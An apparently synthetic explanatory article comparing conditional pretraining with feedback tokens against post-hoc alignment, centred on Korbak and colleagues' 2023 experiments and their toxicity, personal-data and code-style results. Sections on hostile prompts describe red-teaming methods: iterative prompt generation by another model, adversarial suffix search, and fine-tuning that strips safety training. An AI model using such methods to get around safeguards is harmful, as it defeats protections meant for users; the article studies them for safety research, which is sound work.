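# Conditional pretraining with feedback tokens compared with alignment after pretraining

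## What are feedback tokens, and what are they compared with?

Conditional pretraining trains a language model on text labelled with feedback tokens, short markers placed before each passage to show how acceptable it is. A user who later wants acceptable text puts the matching marker before the prompt. Most developers instead train a model on unmarked text, both vile and useful, and correct its behaviour afterwards. Researchers have compared the two methods directly since 2023. The first results favoured marking, though it is less clear that giving feedback during pretraining was the reason.

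### The usual order of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The probability of a whole text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it: p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it assigns more probability to the tokens that did come next. Pretraining does this over an enormous body of text. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses models trained on up to 18 trillion tokens.

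This objective does not distinguish between kinds of text, so training raises the probability of an insult in the data in the same way as that of a recipe. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, concludes that the objective is itself misaligned with human preferences when the data contain things people would not want a model to repeat.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning, which is further training on much smaller and more selective data. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on sample requests paired with good answers, and then train it on preferences. In the best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback,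 people compare pairs of outputs, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which output they would pick. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then shifts the language model towards outputs with a high predicted reward. Other methods train directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Post-hoc alignment is the general name for fine-tuning a base model towards desired behaviour in any of these ways.

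These later stages use a tiny share of the training tokens. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns alignment to the "final 1% of training tokens", and *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier fine-tuning budgets of between 0.1 and 1.6 per cent. These shares don't measure how much the later stages influence the model. The border between stages is also less clear than it once was, since many developers now insert a "mid-training" stage, often for reasoning or a special subject, between pretraining and the rest.

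### One passage in three forms

Suppose a web page contains three sentences about a bakery, one of them abusive. A model could receive the sentences, or their content, in any of the following forms.

| Kind of training | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | The bakery opens at seven. The owner is a worthless idiot. The rye bread sells out by nine. |
| Conditional pretraining | GOOD The bakery opens at seven. BAD The owner is a worthless idiot. GOOD The rye bread sells out by nine. |
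| Post-hoc alignment (supervised) | A request to describe the bakery, paired with the answer "It opens at seven, and the rye bread sells out by nine." |

GOOD and BAD stand for single tokens that the developers add to the model's vocabulary. A scorer, either an automatic classifier or a rule, rates each sentence, and the sentence gets the "good" token if its rating reaches a threshold. The insult stays in the data, and the model learns to predict it, but only after a "bad" token. The fine-tuning example contains no insult, but by then the base model has already trained on this insult and many like it, with nothing to distinguish them from the opening hours.

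Feedback tokens take other forms too. Cui and colleagues write the label in ordinary words on a five-point scale from "low" to "high", or replace it with a critique of one or two sentences. Some researchers tag only the harmful text, and the model learns to predict the tag.

### Where the idea came from

Feedback tokens grew out of two lines of work that had little to do with safety. The older one aimed to control style. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text in which every sequence began with a control code for its source, such as Wikipedia, a particular forum or a collection of product reviews. Given the same opening words, "A knife", the horror code produced a scene of screaming and a spider, while the reviews code produced a contented customer and a rating of 4.0. The codes did not indicate whether anyone approved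 of the text.

The idea of conditioning on approval comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions bring reward. Such programs usually learn to predict reward and then choose actions based on the prediction. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, made the reward an input instead. The program trains on stretches of its own past behavior, with the reward it collected in each stretch treated as the amount requested. After training, a user can request more. In the simplest version, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, the user sets the reward input to its maximum.

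*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied this to the kind of network that language models use. The model reads a repeating sequence of desired future reward, situation and action, and predicts the next action. In one route-finding task, the training data consist only of random walks through a network of points, yet the model produces shortest paths when the desired reward is set high. A model can thus learn good behaviour from mostly mediocre examples, provided that each example is labelled accurately. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge the parallel with their own method, in which the label is a "good" token and the action is a sentence. Castillo and colleagues have since replaced the two tokens with 844 descriptive features of the coming text, which enter the model through a separate channel. These features mostly describe content rather than acceptability.

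### Timing and form

Discussions of this subject often confuse when feedback enters training with what form it takes. The name "conditional pretraining" has added to the confusion. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, a note for the open-source group LAION, presents the method as tagging pretraining data. But to make the models released with the note, the group fine-tuned finished base models on tagged examples (about two million for the largest RedPajama model), so the tokens were introduced after pretraining.

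The best-known method of adding feedback tokens after pretraining is Quark (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), which repeats a cycle of writing, scoring and training. The model writes continuations of a set of prompts, a scorer rates them, and the program sorts them by rating into groups of equal size (five, for toxicity), each with its own reward token. The model then trains on the continuations with their tokens in front, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the next round it writes with the highest-rated group's token in front, so the pool of good examples improves. On prompts from a standard toxicity test, the original GPT-2 model produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 52 per cent of prompts. Quark reduced this to 3.5 per cent, and PPO to 4.4 per cent.

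*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) presents ALT, which keeps the cycle but replaces the learned tokens with phrases ranging from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". The paper reports 62 per cent less toxicity than with PPO. Longer feedback, written freely by another language model, failed to align the model. *MOSAIC* (2026) freezes all of the original model's parameters and learns only control tokens, fewer than ten for each category of harm. These tokens specify a restriction on the output and do not grade training text, so they are feedback tokens only in a loose sense.

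Feedback can also be used during pretraining without feedback tokens. Korbak and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of badly rated text, and filtering, which they write as an objective that gives badly rated documents zero weight. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) aims to improve safety during continued pretraining with an objective other than plain next-token prediction.

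| | Feedback tokens | Another training objective |
|---|---|---|
| During pretraining | "Good" and "bad" tokens (Korbak and colleagues); quality labels (Cui and colleagues); harm tags | Unlikelihood training; filtering; *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* |
| After pretraining | Quark (Lu and colleagues); ALT (Abadal Lloret and colleagues); the LAION models (Rallio); *MOSAIC* | Supervised fine-tuning on good answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback |

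Comparing tagged pretraining with reinforcement learning from human feedback changes both the timing and the form of the feedback, so any difference in results could come from either. To isolate timing, an experiment has to keep the form fixed. Korbak and colleagues did this in 2023 by running the same objectives early and late in training, which is a large part of why their experiment still matters.

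Comparisons within a column can also mislead. Cui and colleagues added the same quality labels at several stages of training and measured skill in mathematics, code and general knowledge. Training a model from scratch with labels raised its average score from 43.1 to 48.7. In supervised fine-tuning on three datasets, the gains were 1.2, 0.8 and 1.7 points. These results don't prove that adding labels earlier is better, because the two sets of figures come from different benchmarks and the fine-tuned models had already been trained with the labels in an earlier stage. Fine-tuning data also contain less bad material to label, which is how Cui and colleagues explain the smaller gains.

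### Two expectations

The timing of alignment may matter because, according to earlier findings cited by Korbak and colleagues, large language models are resistant to forgetting their training data, and larger models are more so. If so, a short fine-tuning stage would not remove what a model learned from undesirable text over trillions of tokens. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) collects several reports of brittle safety training that are consistent with this explanation. Post-hoc alignment often affects only the first few tokens of a response, and hostile prompts or further training on harmless data can get around it. These reports establish that late alignment is fragile, but they don't show that early alignment is sturdier.

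The opposing view is that a good post-hoc stage makes the earlier one irrelevant. People who use an assistant interact only with the fine-tuned model, so if thorough fine-tuning brings a tagged and an untagged base model to the same behaviour, the labelling was wasted effort. Lu and colleagues also argue that undesirable behaviours are too diverse to specify in advance, which favours unlearning them once they appear. A developer who labels a whole corpus for toxicity and then finds that the main problem is flattery has to label and pretrain again, whereas fine-tuning takes less compute to repeat. Castillo and colleagues, who favour early intervention, concede this difficulty and designed their large vocabulary of features to get around it. Quark also trains on the model's own output, so it corrects mistakes the model actually makes, whereas feedback tokens in pretraining label text that other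 people wrote. Finally, Sam and colleagues mention the worry that feedback given too early might damage a model that has not yet learned basic linguistic structure.

Both stages may also contribute. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic documents to the training mix and uses no feedback tokens, reports that its early intervention complements post-training. The decisive comparison would apply the same post-training to two base models that differ only in whether their pretraining text carried feedback tokens, then check whether a difference remains. If none does, the earlier difference between the base models hardly matters to users.

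### The measures

"Safer" can mean different things in different experiments. Korbak and colleagues use a misalignment score, which is the scorer's average rating of how undesirable a model's output is. They calculate it from 4,096 short texts drawn from the model, without any prompt in the main test. The rating is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text is toxic for toxicity, the number of names, addresses and the like per character for personal data, and the number of style guide breaches per character for computer code. "Safer" therefore has a narrow meaning here and doesn't cover a model's aims. The same scorer also labelled the training text, so a model could produce every kind of undesirable text that the scorer misses and still score well.

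Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Sam and colleagues measure it on four standard sets of such requests. For base models, they use the openings of harmful texts and check whether the model completes them.

The misalignment score and the attack success rate measure different things. A polite, well-organised recipe for a poison counts as a successful attack even though its toxicity rating is near zero, while an abusive refusal is rated toxic but counts as a failed attack. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a tenfold fall in a model's toxicity score about how often it would help a poisoner.

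Red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave, can be scored with either measure. Over ten rounds, Korbak and colleagues had another language model write new hostile prompts modeled on the most effective earlier ones, and tracked the misalignment score of the replies. Sam and colleagues used an algorithm to search for a string of characters that makes a model less likely to refuse a harmful request when added to the end of it. They ran the search separately for each model and measured the attack success rate.

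Benign fine-tuning is later training on harmless data, without any intent to change the model's safety. In the experiments of Sam and colleagues, it consists of one pass through a set of school mathematics problems, after which the researchers measure the attack success rate again. Ordinary customers also fine-tune models for harmless reasons, so a safeguard that such training can remove will not last long in use.

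## How can a model learn from undesirable text without imitating it?

A model trained on unmarked text learns a single distribution, in which undesirable text such as insults appears as often as it does in the data. If feedback tokens mark which text passed a scorer and which failed, the model learns a separate distribution for each, and a user can sample only from the one for text that passed. How well this separation works depends on the scorer and the prompt.

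### The conditional objective

Korbak and colleagues cut each training document into segments s₁, s₂, …, sₘ, which are sentences in ordinary prose and lines in computer code. The scorer gives each segment a reward R(sᵢ), a number that is higher for more acceptable text. For toxicity, the reward is minus the classifier's estimate of the probability that the sentence is toxic, so it runs from −1 to 0. The reward decides the feedback token cᵢ:

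cᵢ = "good" if R(sᵢ) ≥ t, and "bad" otherwise

Here t is a threshold that the developers choose. Training then maximises the log-probability of the whole marked sequence:

L = log p(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …, cₘ, sₘ)

Conditional pretraining applies the standard pretraining objective to altered text. In the published code, catalogued in Ecosyste.ms' *pretraining-with-human-feedback* (2023), standard and conditional pretraining use the same loss function and differ only in how the program prepares the data.

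The log-probability is a sum of two kinds of terms. The terms log p(sᵢ | cᵢ and everything earlier) train the model to write segments that fit their tokens. The terms log p(cᵢ | everything earlier) train it to predict whether the next segment will pass. Korbak and colleagues don't use those predictions, though later work on harm tags does. The predictions also cause a practical problem when the model generates text.

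Earlier methods such as CTRL put one control code at the start of a long sequence. Korbak and colleagues found that tokens work substantially better in front of every segment. The bakery page from the previous section suggests why, since a single label for the page would mislabel either the two harmless sentences or the insult. The drawback of short segments is that the toxicity classifier rates each sentence by itself. If the page went on "Everyone in town agrees", that sentence would probably get a "good" token, although it endorses the insult. Code has a similar problem, because whether a line breaks the style guide can depend on the lines above it.

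The threshold for toxicity was very strict. A sentence got the "good" token only if its estimated probability of being toxic was at most 0.00056. Korbak and colleagues said in replies to readers of their post about the work that about 5 per cent qualified. "Bad" therefore meant something like "not among the very safest", and most text with that token was presumably harmless. For personal data and code, the threshold was zero, so a segment got the "bad" token if it contained even one detected name or style breach.

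Korbak and colleagues also left a random 1 per cent of sentences unmarked. This slightly improved the model's general ability, measured by how closely its probabilities matched those of the much larger GPT-3, and had a negligible effect on the misalignment score. They conjecture that a small amount of unmarked text helps because ordinary text, which has no markers, would otherwise differ from everything in the training data. The settings of the finished toxicity model, published as *hungry_saha* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, include the same 1 per cent and name the two tokens "aligned" and "misaligned". The names don't affect what the model learns, because each token gets its meaning only from the text that follows it.

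### Writing from the "good" token

To get acceptable text without a prompt, Korbak and colleagues give the model the marker for a new document, followed by "good". Because nearly every training sentence had a feedback token in front of it, the model is likely to produce another one after its first sentence. That token could easily be "bad", which preceded 95 per cent of the training sentences, and "bad" text would follow. For toxicity and personal data, the researchers therefore set the probability of both tokens to zero at every step. For code, they block only "bad", so the model may still write "good" before each new line, and a program removes these tokens afterwards.

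Blocking both tokens means that only the first sentence of the output has a "good" token directly in front of it, while later sentences have no token. In training, the only sentences without a token were the 1 per cent that the researchers left unmarked, chosen at random regardless of rating. So the objective doesn't directly train the model to make the second sentence acceptable, except that acceptable sentences tend to follow acceptable ones. The model may well learn more generally to continue as it began, but the objective doesn't require this. The procedure for code avoids this gap because the token can recur on every line.

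### What Bayes' rule predicts

Take a single segment x with nothing before it, and let p(x) be its probability in the unmarked data. Among the segments that follow a "good" token, its probability is

p(x | good) = p(good | x) · p(x) / p(good)

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given evidence, which here is that the scorer passed the text. p(good | x) is the probability that x passes, and p(good) is the share of all text that passes. A model that fitted the marked data perfectly would generate each text x with probability p(x | good) when started from "good".

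The scorer always gives the same text the same label, so p(good | x) is 1 for a text that passes and 0 for one that fails. Conditioning on "good" therefore removes failing texts from the distribution and makes every passing text more probable by the same factor, 1/p(good). This leaves the proportions among passing texts unchanged. If recipes are three times as common as weather reports among the passing texts, they stay three times as common after "good".

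Conditioning on "good" can still produce abusive text, because the scorer's judgments can differ from ours. Suppose a careful human reader would call 10 per cent of possible continuations abusive, and the scorer labels 5 per cent of the abusive ones and 98 per cent of the harmless ones "good". Of 1,000 continuations, 100 are abusive and 900 are harmless, so the scorer labels 5 abusive and 882 harmless ones "good". Conditioning on "good" therefore leaves 5 abusive texts among 887, or about 0.56 per cent.

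If a user supplies a hostile prompt and 90 per cent of continuations are then abusive, the same scorer passes 45 of the 900 abusive continuations in a sample of 1,000, along with 98 of the 100 harmless ones. Abusive text now makes up 45 of the 143 continuations that pass, or about 31 per cent.

More data or a larger network can't lower the rate below 0.56 per cent. They can bring the model closer to p(x | good), but that distribution itself contains the abuse the scorer let through. Only a better scorer or a different threshold can change that. The misalignment score won't reveal this abuse, because the same scorer produces the score.

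The 31 per cent is easier to understand as odds, the ratio of abusive to harmless text. Conditioning on "good" multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.98, which cuts them roughly twentyfold whatever the prompt. But the hostile prompt had raised them 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. The token and the prompt are both evidence about the text to come, and here the prompt is the stronger evidence. Something like this happened in red-teaming, where the worst prompt that Korbak and colleagues found for their marked model drew replies with an average toxicity rating of 0.16, compared with 0.96 for the worst prompt they found for the standard model.

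A stricter threshold helps if it reduces the pass rate for abusive text by a larger proportion than the pass rate for harmless text. Suppose the scorer passes only 0.05 per cent of abusive continuations and 5.5 per cent of harmless ones, so that about 5 per cent of ordinary text qualifies, as in the toxicity experiment. These pass rates are invented, like the earlier ones, but they illustrate the effect of a stricter threshold.

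| Abusive share of continuations | Ordinary opening | Hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Without a feedback token | 10% | 90% |
| After "good", lenient threshold | 0.56% | 31% |
| After "good", strict threshold | 0.10% | 7.6% |

Under a strict threshold, the model's "good" distribution imitates only a twentieth of the data. Along with low toxicity, the model learns whatever else sets that text apart, such as a dry tone or a narrow range of subjects. The "bad" token also becomes a much weaker sign of abuse. Under the lenient threshold, 84 per cent of ordinary text marked "bad" is abusive, compared with 10.5 per cent under the strict one, which is hardly more than in unmarked text.

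A real model also falls short of the target that Bayes' rule describes, because a network of finite size only approximates it. If the toxicity model had learned its conditional distribution perfectly, every sentence it wrote directly after "good" would have a rating of at most 0.00056. Its samples had an average rating of 0.0011, about twice that. The comparison is rough, because Korbak and colleagues rated whole samples of up to 128 tokens instead of single sentences, and the later sentences in a sample had no feedback token of their own.

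### Where the token goes when there is a prompt

With a prompt, the developers have to choose whether the token comes before it or after it. In their red-teaming runs, Korbak and colleagues put "good" first, then the hostile prompt, and let the model continue. Many of these prompts break off in mid-sentence. Call the prompt u and the continuation v. The rule becomes

p(v | good, u) = p(good | u, v) · p(v | u) / p(good | u)

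The scorer now rates the complete sentence, including the prompt. If u is so abusive that the scorer would rate the sentence bad with almost any ending, p(good | u) is close to zero, and the training data contain almost no sentences that begin with "good" and then u. The formula is then of little use for predicting the model's behaviour, which depends on how the model generalises from milder examples.

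For a fixed set of challenging prompts, the settings that Hugging Face hosts place the token after the prompt, so it applies only to the new text, as a user would want. But in training the tokens appeared only at the start of segments, so a prompt that stops mid-sentence puts the token in an unfamiliar position. If the prompt ends with a full stop, the token can mark the start of a new sentence, and the hostile sentence before it serves only as context.

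### The same idea in reinforcement learning

Conditional pretraining resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback more closely than the two procedures suggest. In the latter, the algorithm usually charges a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Korbak shows in his thesis that seeking reward under this penalty has a best possible result, which is

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here p₀ is the base model, r is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. He reads this as Bayes' rule too, with the base model as the prior belief and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. If the preference is yes or no, one can replace the exponential with a function b(x) that equals 1 for acceptable text and 0 for the rest. The result is p₀(x) · b(x) / Z, the conditional distribution derived above with the base model in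 place of the data.

Conditional pretraining also treats all texts above the threshold alike, whereas reinforcement learning always favours texts with higher rewards. Without the drift penalty, the optimum in reinforcement learning is to produce only the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues compare conditional pretraining to quantilization, a proposal to choose among the top few per cent of options instead of always taking the best one. They consider this approach safer because training doesn't push the model towards extreme scores from a flawed scorer. That seems right, but the "good" distribution still includes every text the scorer wrongly passed with a less extreme score.

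Developers can also sample from p(x | good) without special training by scoring a standard model's outputs and discarding those that fail. If 5 per cent pass, each accepted text takes 20 attempts on average, and the scorer has to run whenever the model is in use. With conditional pretraining, developers instead score the training data once.

### How filtering differs

An alternative is to delete the failing text before training. For an isolated segment and a perfect learner, this gives the same distribution as conditioning, because deleting every failing x and rescaling the rest gives passing text probability p(x)/p(good) and failing text probability zero, which is p(x | good). The scorer's errors carry over, so in the example a model trained on the filtered text would also produce abuse 0.56 per cent of the time.

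The filter that Korbak and colleagues used in practice works on whole documents:

L = log p(x) if the average reward of the segments in x exceeds t, and 0 otherwise

For toxicity, the filter kept the best-rated quarter of the documents, and the filtered model trained on them about four times so that it saw as many tokens as the other models. Because the filter used each document's average score, it kept occasional insults in well-rated documents and removed harmless sentences in badly rated ones.

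Even an ideal filter would differ from conditioning in two ways, one of which is that filtering loses knowledge. A forum thread about a medicine may be full of swearing and also contain the only description of a rare side effect. Filtering removes both. A marked model still trains on the thread, mostly after "bad" tokens. Because it uses the same parameters for both kinds of text, what it learns there can help it write a sober answer after "good". Korbak and colleagues describe this as separating the learning of representations, the internal features with which a model encodes text, from the choice of what to generate. They base this on fine-tuning tests in which marked models performed similarly to standard ones. However, the network has to learn this separation, and the training objective has no term that transfers facts while blocking habits.

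The other difference is that marked data includes acceptable sentences that follow abusive text. In the marked bakery page, the sentence about rye bread follows an insult and carries a "good" token, so the model gets a direct example of how to continue acceptably after abuse. Training on many such pages teaches it p(x | context, good) for contexts that contain abuse. A strict filter removes all such contexts, so a model trained on the remaining data has to extrapolate when a user pastes in an offensive message. This is the main theoretical reason to expect that marking will hold up better than filtering against hostile prompts, but it doesn't establish how large the advantage is.

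Marking also leaves the model able to produce undesirable text. Korbak and colleagues confirmed to a reader that their models tended to write toxic text after the "bad" token, though not always, because much harmless text had also carried that token. The same reader had proposed deleting the token from the vocabulary and the parameters before release, so that anyone who wanted the "bad" mode would have to rediscover it. The model would still retain what it had learned from the text marked with that token. A later section discusses whether removing the text itself is safer, which has to be tested by experiment.

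### Unlikelihood and reward weighting

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional pretraining and filtering with three other objectives, none of which uses tokens. Unlikelihood training keeps the bad text and pushes its probability down:

L = Σ log p(sᵢ | earlier text), over segments with R(sᵢ) > t
 + α · Σ log(1 − p(w | earlier text)), over every token w in the remaining segments

1 − p(w | earlier text) is the total probability of all tokens other than w, so the second line rewards the model for giving those tokens more probability. The number α sets the weight of this reward. The researchers used an α of 1 for toxicity and personal data, and 0.01 for code.

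The second line, however, lowers the probability of every word in a bad sentence. In "The owner is a worthless idiot", it penalizes "is" and "a" along with "idiot". It also penalizes words more heavily when the model gave them a high probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 contributes log 0.1, or about −2.3, while one with a probability of 0.01 contributes only −0.01. The high-probability words are often just grammatical ones, which may help to explain why the method's results varied so much between tasks. The objective also doesn't show the model what to write in place of the insult, whereas a "good" token comes with examples of acceptable text.

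Reward-weighted regression, a method from reinforcement learning, trains on everything and varies how much each segment counts:

L = Σ log p(sᵢ | earlier text) · exp(R(sᵢ)/β)

For an isolated segment, the optimal distribution under this kind of weighted objective is the data distribution multiplied by the weights and rescaled, here p(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z. Korbak derived the same formula for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, where p(x) is the base model's distribution instead of the training data's. Filtering also weights the data, but uses only weights of 0 and 1.

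The effect of the weighting depends on β, for which Korbak and colleagues chose 1 in the toxicity runs. Since the reward lies between −1 and 0, the weights lie between exp(−1), about 0.37, and 1. The most toxic sentence in the corpus therefore still counts for more than a third as much as the least toxic, and the model still trains to imitate it. In the worked example, if abusive text has a reward near −1 and harmless text a reward near 0, this weighting lowers the abusive share from 10 per cent to about 3.9 per cent, and after the hostile prompt from 90 per cent to about 77 per cent. Conditioning with the lenient scorer lowered these shares to 0.56 per cent and 31 per cent. As this would suggest, reward weighting improved the measured scores only slightly. A smaller β would separate the two kinds of text more sharply, but would also make the objective more like a filter.

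Advantage-weighted regression replaces the reward with the advantage, the difference between the reward a segment received and the reward one would have expected at that point:

L = α · Σ log p(w | earlier text) · exp(A(w)/β) − (1 − α) · Σ (V(w) − R(sᵢ))²

Both sums run over every token w of every segment sᵢ. V(w) is a running forecast of the segment's reward, and the second sum trains it by penalising its squared error. The advantage, A(w) = R(sᵢ) − V(w), measures how much better the segment is than the forecast from its context. For example, a sentence with a reward of −0.1 in the middle of a vicious quarrel, where the forecast is −0.8, has an advantage of 0.7 and, with β at 1, a weight of about 2. In a cookery article with a forecast of −0.05, the same sentence has a weight of about 0.95. The model therefore trains hardest on text that is better than its context suggested, which is the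 kind of text one would want it to write after a hostile prompt.

The reward forecast comes from a small layer added on top of the language model and shares all the model's other parameters, so the network has to predict rewards and text at the same time. The language term in the loss has coefficient α, and the forecasting term has coefficient 1 − α. α was 0.5 for toxicity and personal data, and 0.05 for code, where the forecasting term therefore had nineteen times the coefficient of the language term. Bad text still gets a positive weight, as it does under plain reward weighting, because an exponential never reaches zero.

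## What did the first controlled comparison find?

Korbak and colleagues presented their experiment at a machine learning conference in July 2023 and recommended using human preferences from the start of training instead of waiting until fine-tuning. Their models trained with feedback tokens lost little ability and wrote far less text that the scorers rated as undesirable, compared with standard models. They also did better than models that received feedback only in the last half or tenth of training. This second advantage is smaller than the paper's wording suggests, at least on the one task for which the text gives figures, and the timing of the feedback is only one of several possible explanations for it.

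### The design

Every model had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which Korbak and colleagues chose as the most efficient amount for that size. The toxicity and personal data tasks used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public collection of mixed text, and the code style task used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub. For each task, the researchers trained one model with the standard objective and one with each of the five feedback objectives: conditional pretraining, filtering, unlikelihood training, reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression.

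Existing programs did the scoring. Detoxify, a classifier trained mostly on online comments, rated toxicity. Scrubadub searched for personal data such as email addresses, phone numbers and login details, and also flagged the names of people, places and organisations. A mention of Paris could therefore count against a model just as a leaked phone number would. A style checker counted violations in code of PEP 8, the standard style guide for Python.

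Each misalignment score is based on 4,096 texts that the model generated with sampling settings that favour likely words, so the texts show how the model usually writes.

Their main measure of ability was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They had GPT-3 write 4,096 texts of at most 64 tokens and compared the probability that each model gave to those texts:

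D ≈ (1/N) · Σ log [ p_GPT-3(xᵢ) / p_model(xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is one of the N texts. D is zero if the small model assigns GPT-3's texts the same probabilities as GPT-3 does, and it grows as the small model assigns them lower probabilities. For code, the researchers replaced GPT-3 with Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model for programming.

A low divergence probably indicates a more capable model, but the measure is biased against models trained with feedback. GPT-3 was trained on unmarked text, so the scorer would fail some of the texts it generates. A model that never produced failing text would give those texts a probability of zero, making its divergence infinite. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours models trained the way GPT-3 was, so they added ordinary benchmarks.

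Tuning slightly favoured the feedback objectives. Most of them have their own settings, such as the threshold for a "good" token, and the researchers picked the values that gave the best combination of misalignment score and divergence, the same two measures they then reported. Standard pretraining has no such settings. The advantage probably matters little for the largest differences, but it could affect close rankings.

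### Scores without a prompt

On toxicity, the standard model had an average misalignment score of 0.0141 and the marked model 0.0011, nearly thirteen times lower. If every text were either entirely toxic or entirely harmless, these scores would mean about 58 toxic texts out of 4,096 from the standard model and four or five from the marked model. Korbak and colleagues also estimated the worst rating to expect among 25 texts, and found reductions of a similar order in such worst-case measures.

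All five feedback objectives lowered misalignment scores, but by very different amounts. Conditional pretraining had the lowest score on toxicity and personal data, and came second to filtering on code. It was also the only method on the Pareto frontier in all three tasks, meaning no other feedback objective had both a lower misalignment score and a lower divergence from GPT-3. A caption in the paper calls it strictly optimal on code as well, but this conflicts with the text, which reports a lower score for filtering.

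Filtering had the best or second-best score on every task, but it also had the largest divergence from GPT-3 of any method on the personal data and code tasks. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but improved the scores for personal data and code only slightly. The two reward-weighting methods barely improved on standard pretraining and considerably increased the divergence from GPT-3.

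Some of the gaps between objectives may come from differences in batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update of its parameters. On toxicity, both reward-weighting methods used batches of 1,024, while the other methods used batches of 64, so the reward-weighted models received a sixteenth as many updates from the same amount of text. The researchers reasonably chose the batch size for each objective by its training loss, but the comparison can't show whether the weighting or the small number of updates made these models perform poorly.

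The scores of the marked and filtered models fell throughout training, with no clear sign of levelling off. In their post about the work, Korbak and colleagues noted that the curves resemble a power law, in which each doubling of the data lowers the score by about the same proportion. They inferred that more training data would lower the scores further. The curves are also relevant to when feedback should be introduced, because they show that a model's score depends on how much labelled text it has trained on.

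### Hostile prompts

Unprompted text is an easy test, so the researchers also red-teamed the models. The attacker was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. For toxicity, the search began with a pool of human-written prompts from a standard set of difficult ones. Korbak and colleagues repeated the following steps for ten rounds:

1. Generate 512 replies to each new prompt and average their ratings, which gives the prompt a score u.
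2. Draw four prompts from the pool, with weights proportional to exp(u/β).
3. Show these four to InstructGPT as examples, ask for more of the same kind, and add 20 new prompts to the pool.

The number β determines how strongly the search favors prompts whose replies have high average ratings. It was 0.1 for toxicity, so a prompt was about twenty times as likely to serve as an example as one with an average rating 0.3 lower. The researchers ran ten trials for each model and task.

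After all ten rounds, the marked model's scores on toxicity and personal data were up to ten times lower than the standard model's. They were also much lower than the standard model's scores after a single round. Filtering was also among the most robust methods. But the scores of every feedback-trained model rose from round to round, with no clear plateau by the tenth, so the experiment did not show how bad the replies would become under a longer search. The attacker only needed to be able to send prompts and see the replies, without access to a model's parameters.

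Unlikelihood training gave the best result on toxicity by a wide margin and the worst on personal data. The toxicity result was not an accident of the search, because the same model also did unusually well on a fixed set of difficult prompts. The most effective prompts found against each model show the difference:

| Average rating of replies to the worst prompt found | Standard | Conditional | Unlikelihood |
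|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| Personal data | 0.036 | 0.058 | not listed |
| Code style | 0.41 | 0.71 | not listed |

On personal data and code, the worst prompt degraded the marked model's output more than the standard model's, although the paper does not discuss this. The personal-data prompt was a list of five invented email addresses, which a model can easily continue with more addresses. A score of 0.058 means roughly one detected item every 17 characters, about what such a list would produce, so the "good" token did not outweigh the pattern in the prompt.

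The code figure is harder to interpret because the researchers scored the prompt and the reply together on that task. The worst prompt for the marked model was a line of ten assignments with no spaces, which breaks the style guide many times in only 40 characters, so much of the 0.71 may come from the prompt itself. These figures are also single extreme cases, which vary more by chance than averages do. Still, a person trying to extract personal data needs only one prompt that works, and marking gave no protection on that measure.

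The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because the researchers tuned the attack, including the number of examples and of new prompts per round, to get the worst replies from the standard model. An attacker who tuned it against the marked model might have gotten worse replies from it.

### What the marked models could still do

A model could get a low toxicity score by writing little of any use, so Korbak and colleagues also tested ability in several ways. One test was LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The marked models were slightly more accurate on it than the standard ones, in both the toxicity and the personal-data versions. Most other feedback objectives lowered accuracy, especially in the toxicity version, where unlikelihood training did very badly. The model trained that way was the most resistant to hostile prompts, but it was also poor at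 predicting ordinary text.

GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on eight of these tasks and averaged the results over three attempts.

| Average GLUE score | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional pretraining | 71.4 | 72.5 |
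| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

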